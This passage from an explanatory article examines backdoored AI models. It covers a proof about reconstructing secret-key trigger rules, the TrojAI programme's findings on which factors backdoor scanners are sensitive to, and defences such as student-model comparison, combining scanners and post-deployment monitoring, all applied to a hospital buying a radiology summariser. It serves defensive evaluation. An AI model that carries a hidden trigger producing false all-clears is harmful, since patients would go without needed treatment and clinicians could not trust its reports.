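Kaneko tested two trigger rules, each dependent on a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With the harder rule, both stayed at chance level.

The hospital can't apply this proof directly because it has no labelled examples of triggered requests. Kaneko assumes that the defender has them and points out that access to the parameters doesn't provide them. The proof also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It could become relevant after an incident, if the hospital had collected enough false all-clears to serve as examples. The proof doesn't cover a vendor who alters the parameters directly or tampers with the random numbers. A stranger who can only slip examples into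 the vendor's data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than the vendor has.

### What TrojAI's team concluded

Drawing lessons from the programme, Reese and colleagues believe that the tools can help secure AI systems, but say that anyone deploying a model should also carry out a risk assessment.

Their sensitivity analysis gives the most useful guidance on which differences matter. Many scanners still worked well when the network design or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the model's accuracy, the noise level, the characteristics of the trigger, and training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Some of the differences that matter most are therefore hard for a buyer to check. The hospital can easily find out the network design of its radiology model and look for a challenge that used the same one, but it would have to ask the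 vendor for the training details, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

Model size also matters. Reese and colleagues write that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are appearing faster than defences can keep up. They list models above about seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all, along with speech models, advanced reasoning models and autonomous AI agents. If the vendor built the summariser on a much larger model, even the best TrojAI score is weak evidence that a detection tool would work on it.

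They are more optimistic about working with little reference material, which is the hospital's usual situation. Most teams adapted their scanners to rounds with few or no backdoored examples. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then measures how far they differ from it. The students tend to differ more from a backdoored model, presumably because they see only ordinary inputs and never learn the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues caution that detection from so little data is very difficult in theory, particularly against backdoors that use cryptography.

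Combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from a single team. Two tools that look for the same trace will probably miss the same backdoors, so a hospital that can afford two scans should choose tools that work in different ways, perhaps one that examines the model's parameters and one that searches for triggers.

For the remaining risk, they recommend checking where a model and its data came from, filtering inputs, and continuously monitoring the model once it is in use. In the hospital, a doctor could read a random sample of the reports that the model summarised as needing no treatment. If false all-clears were common enough to appear in the sample, the doctor would catch them even if no scanner could detect the backdoor.
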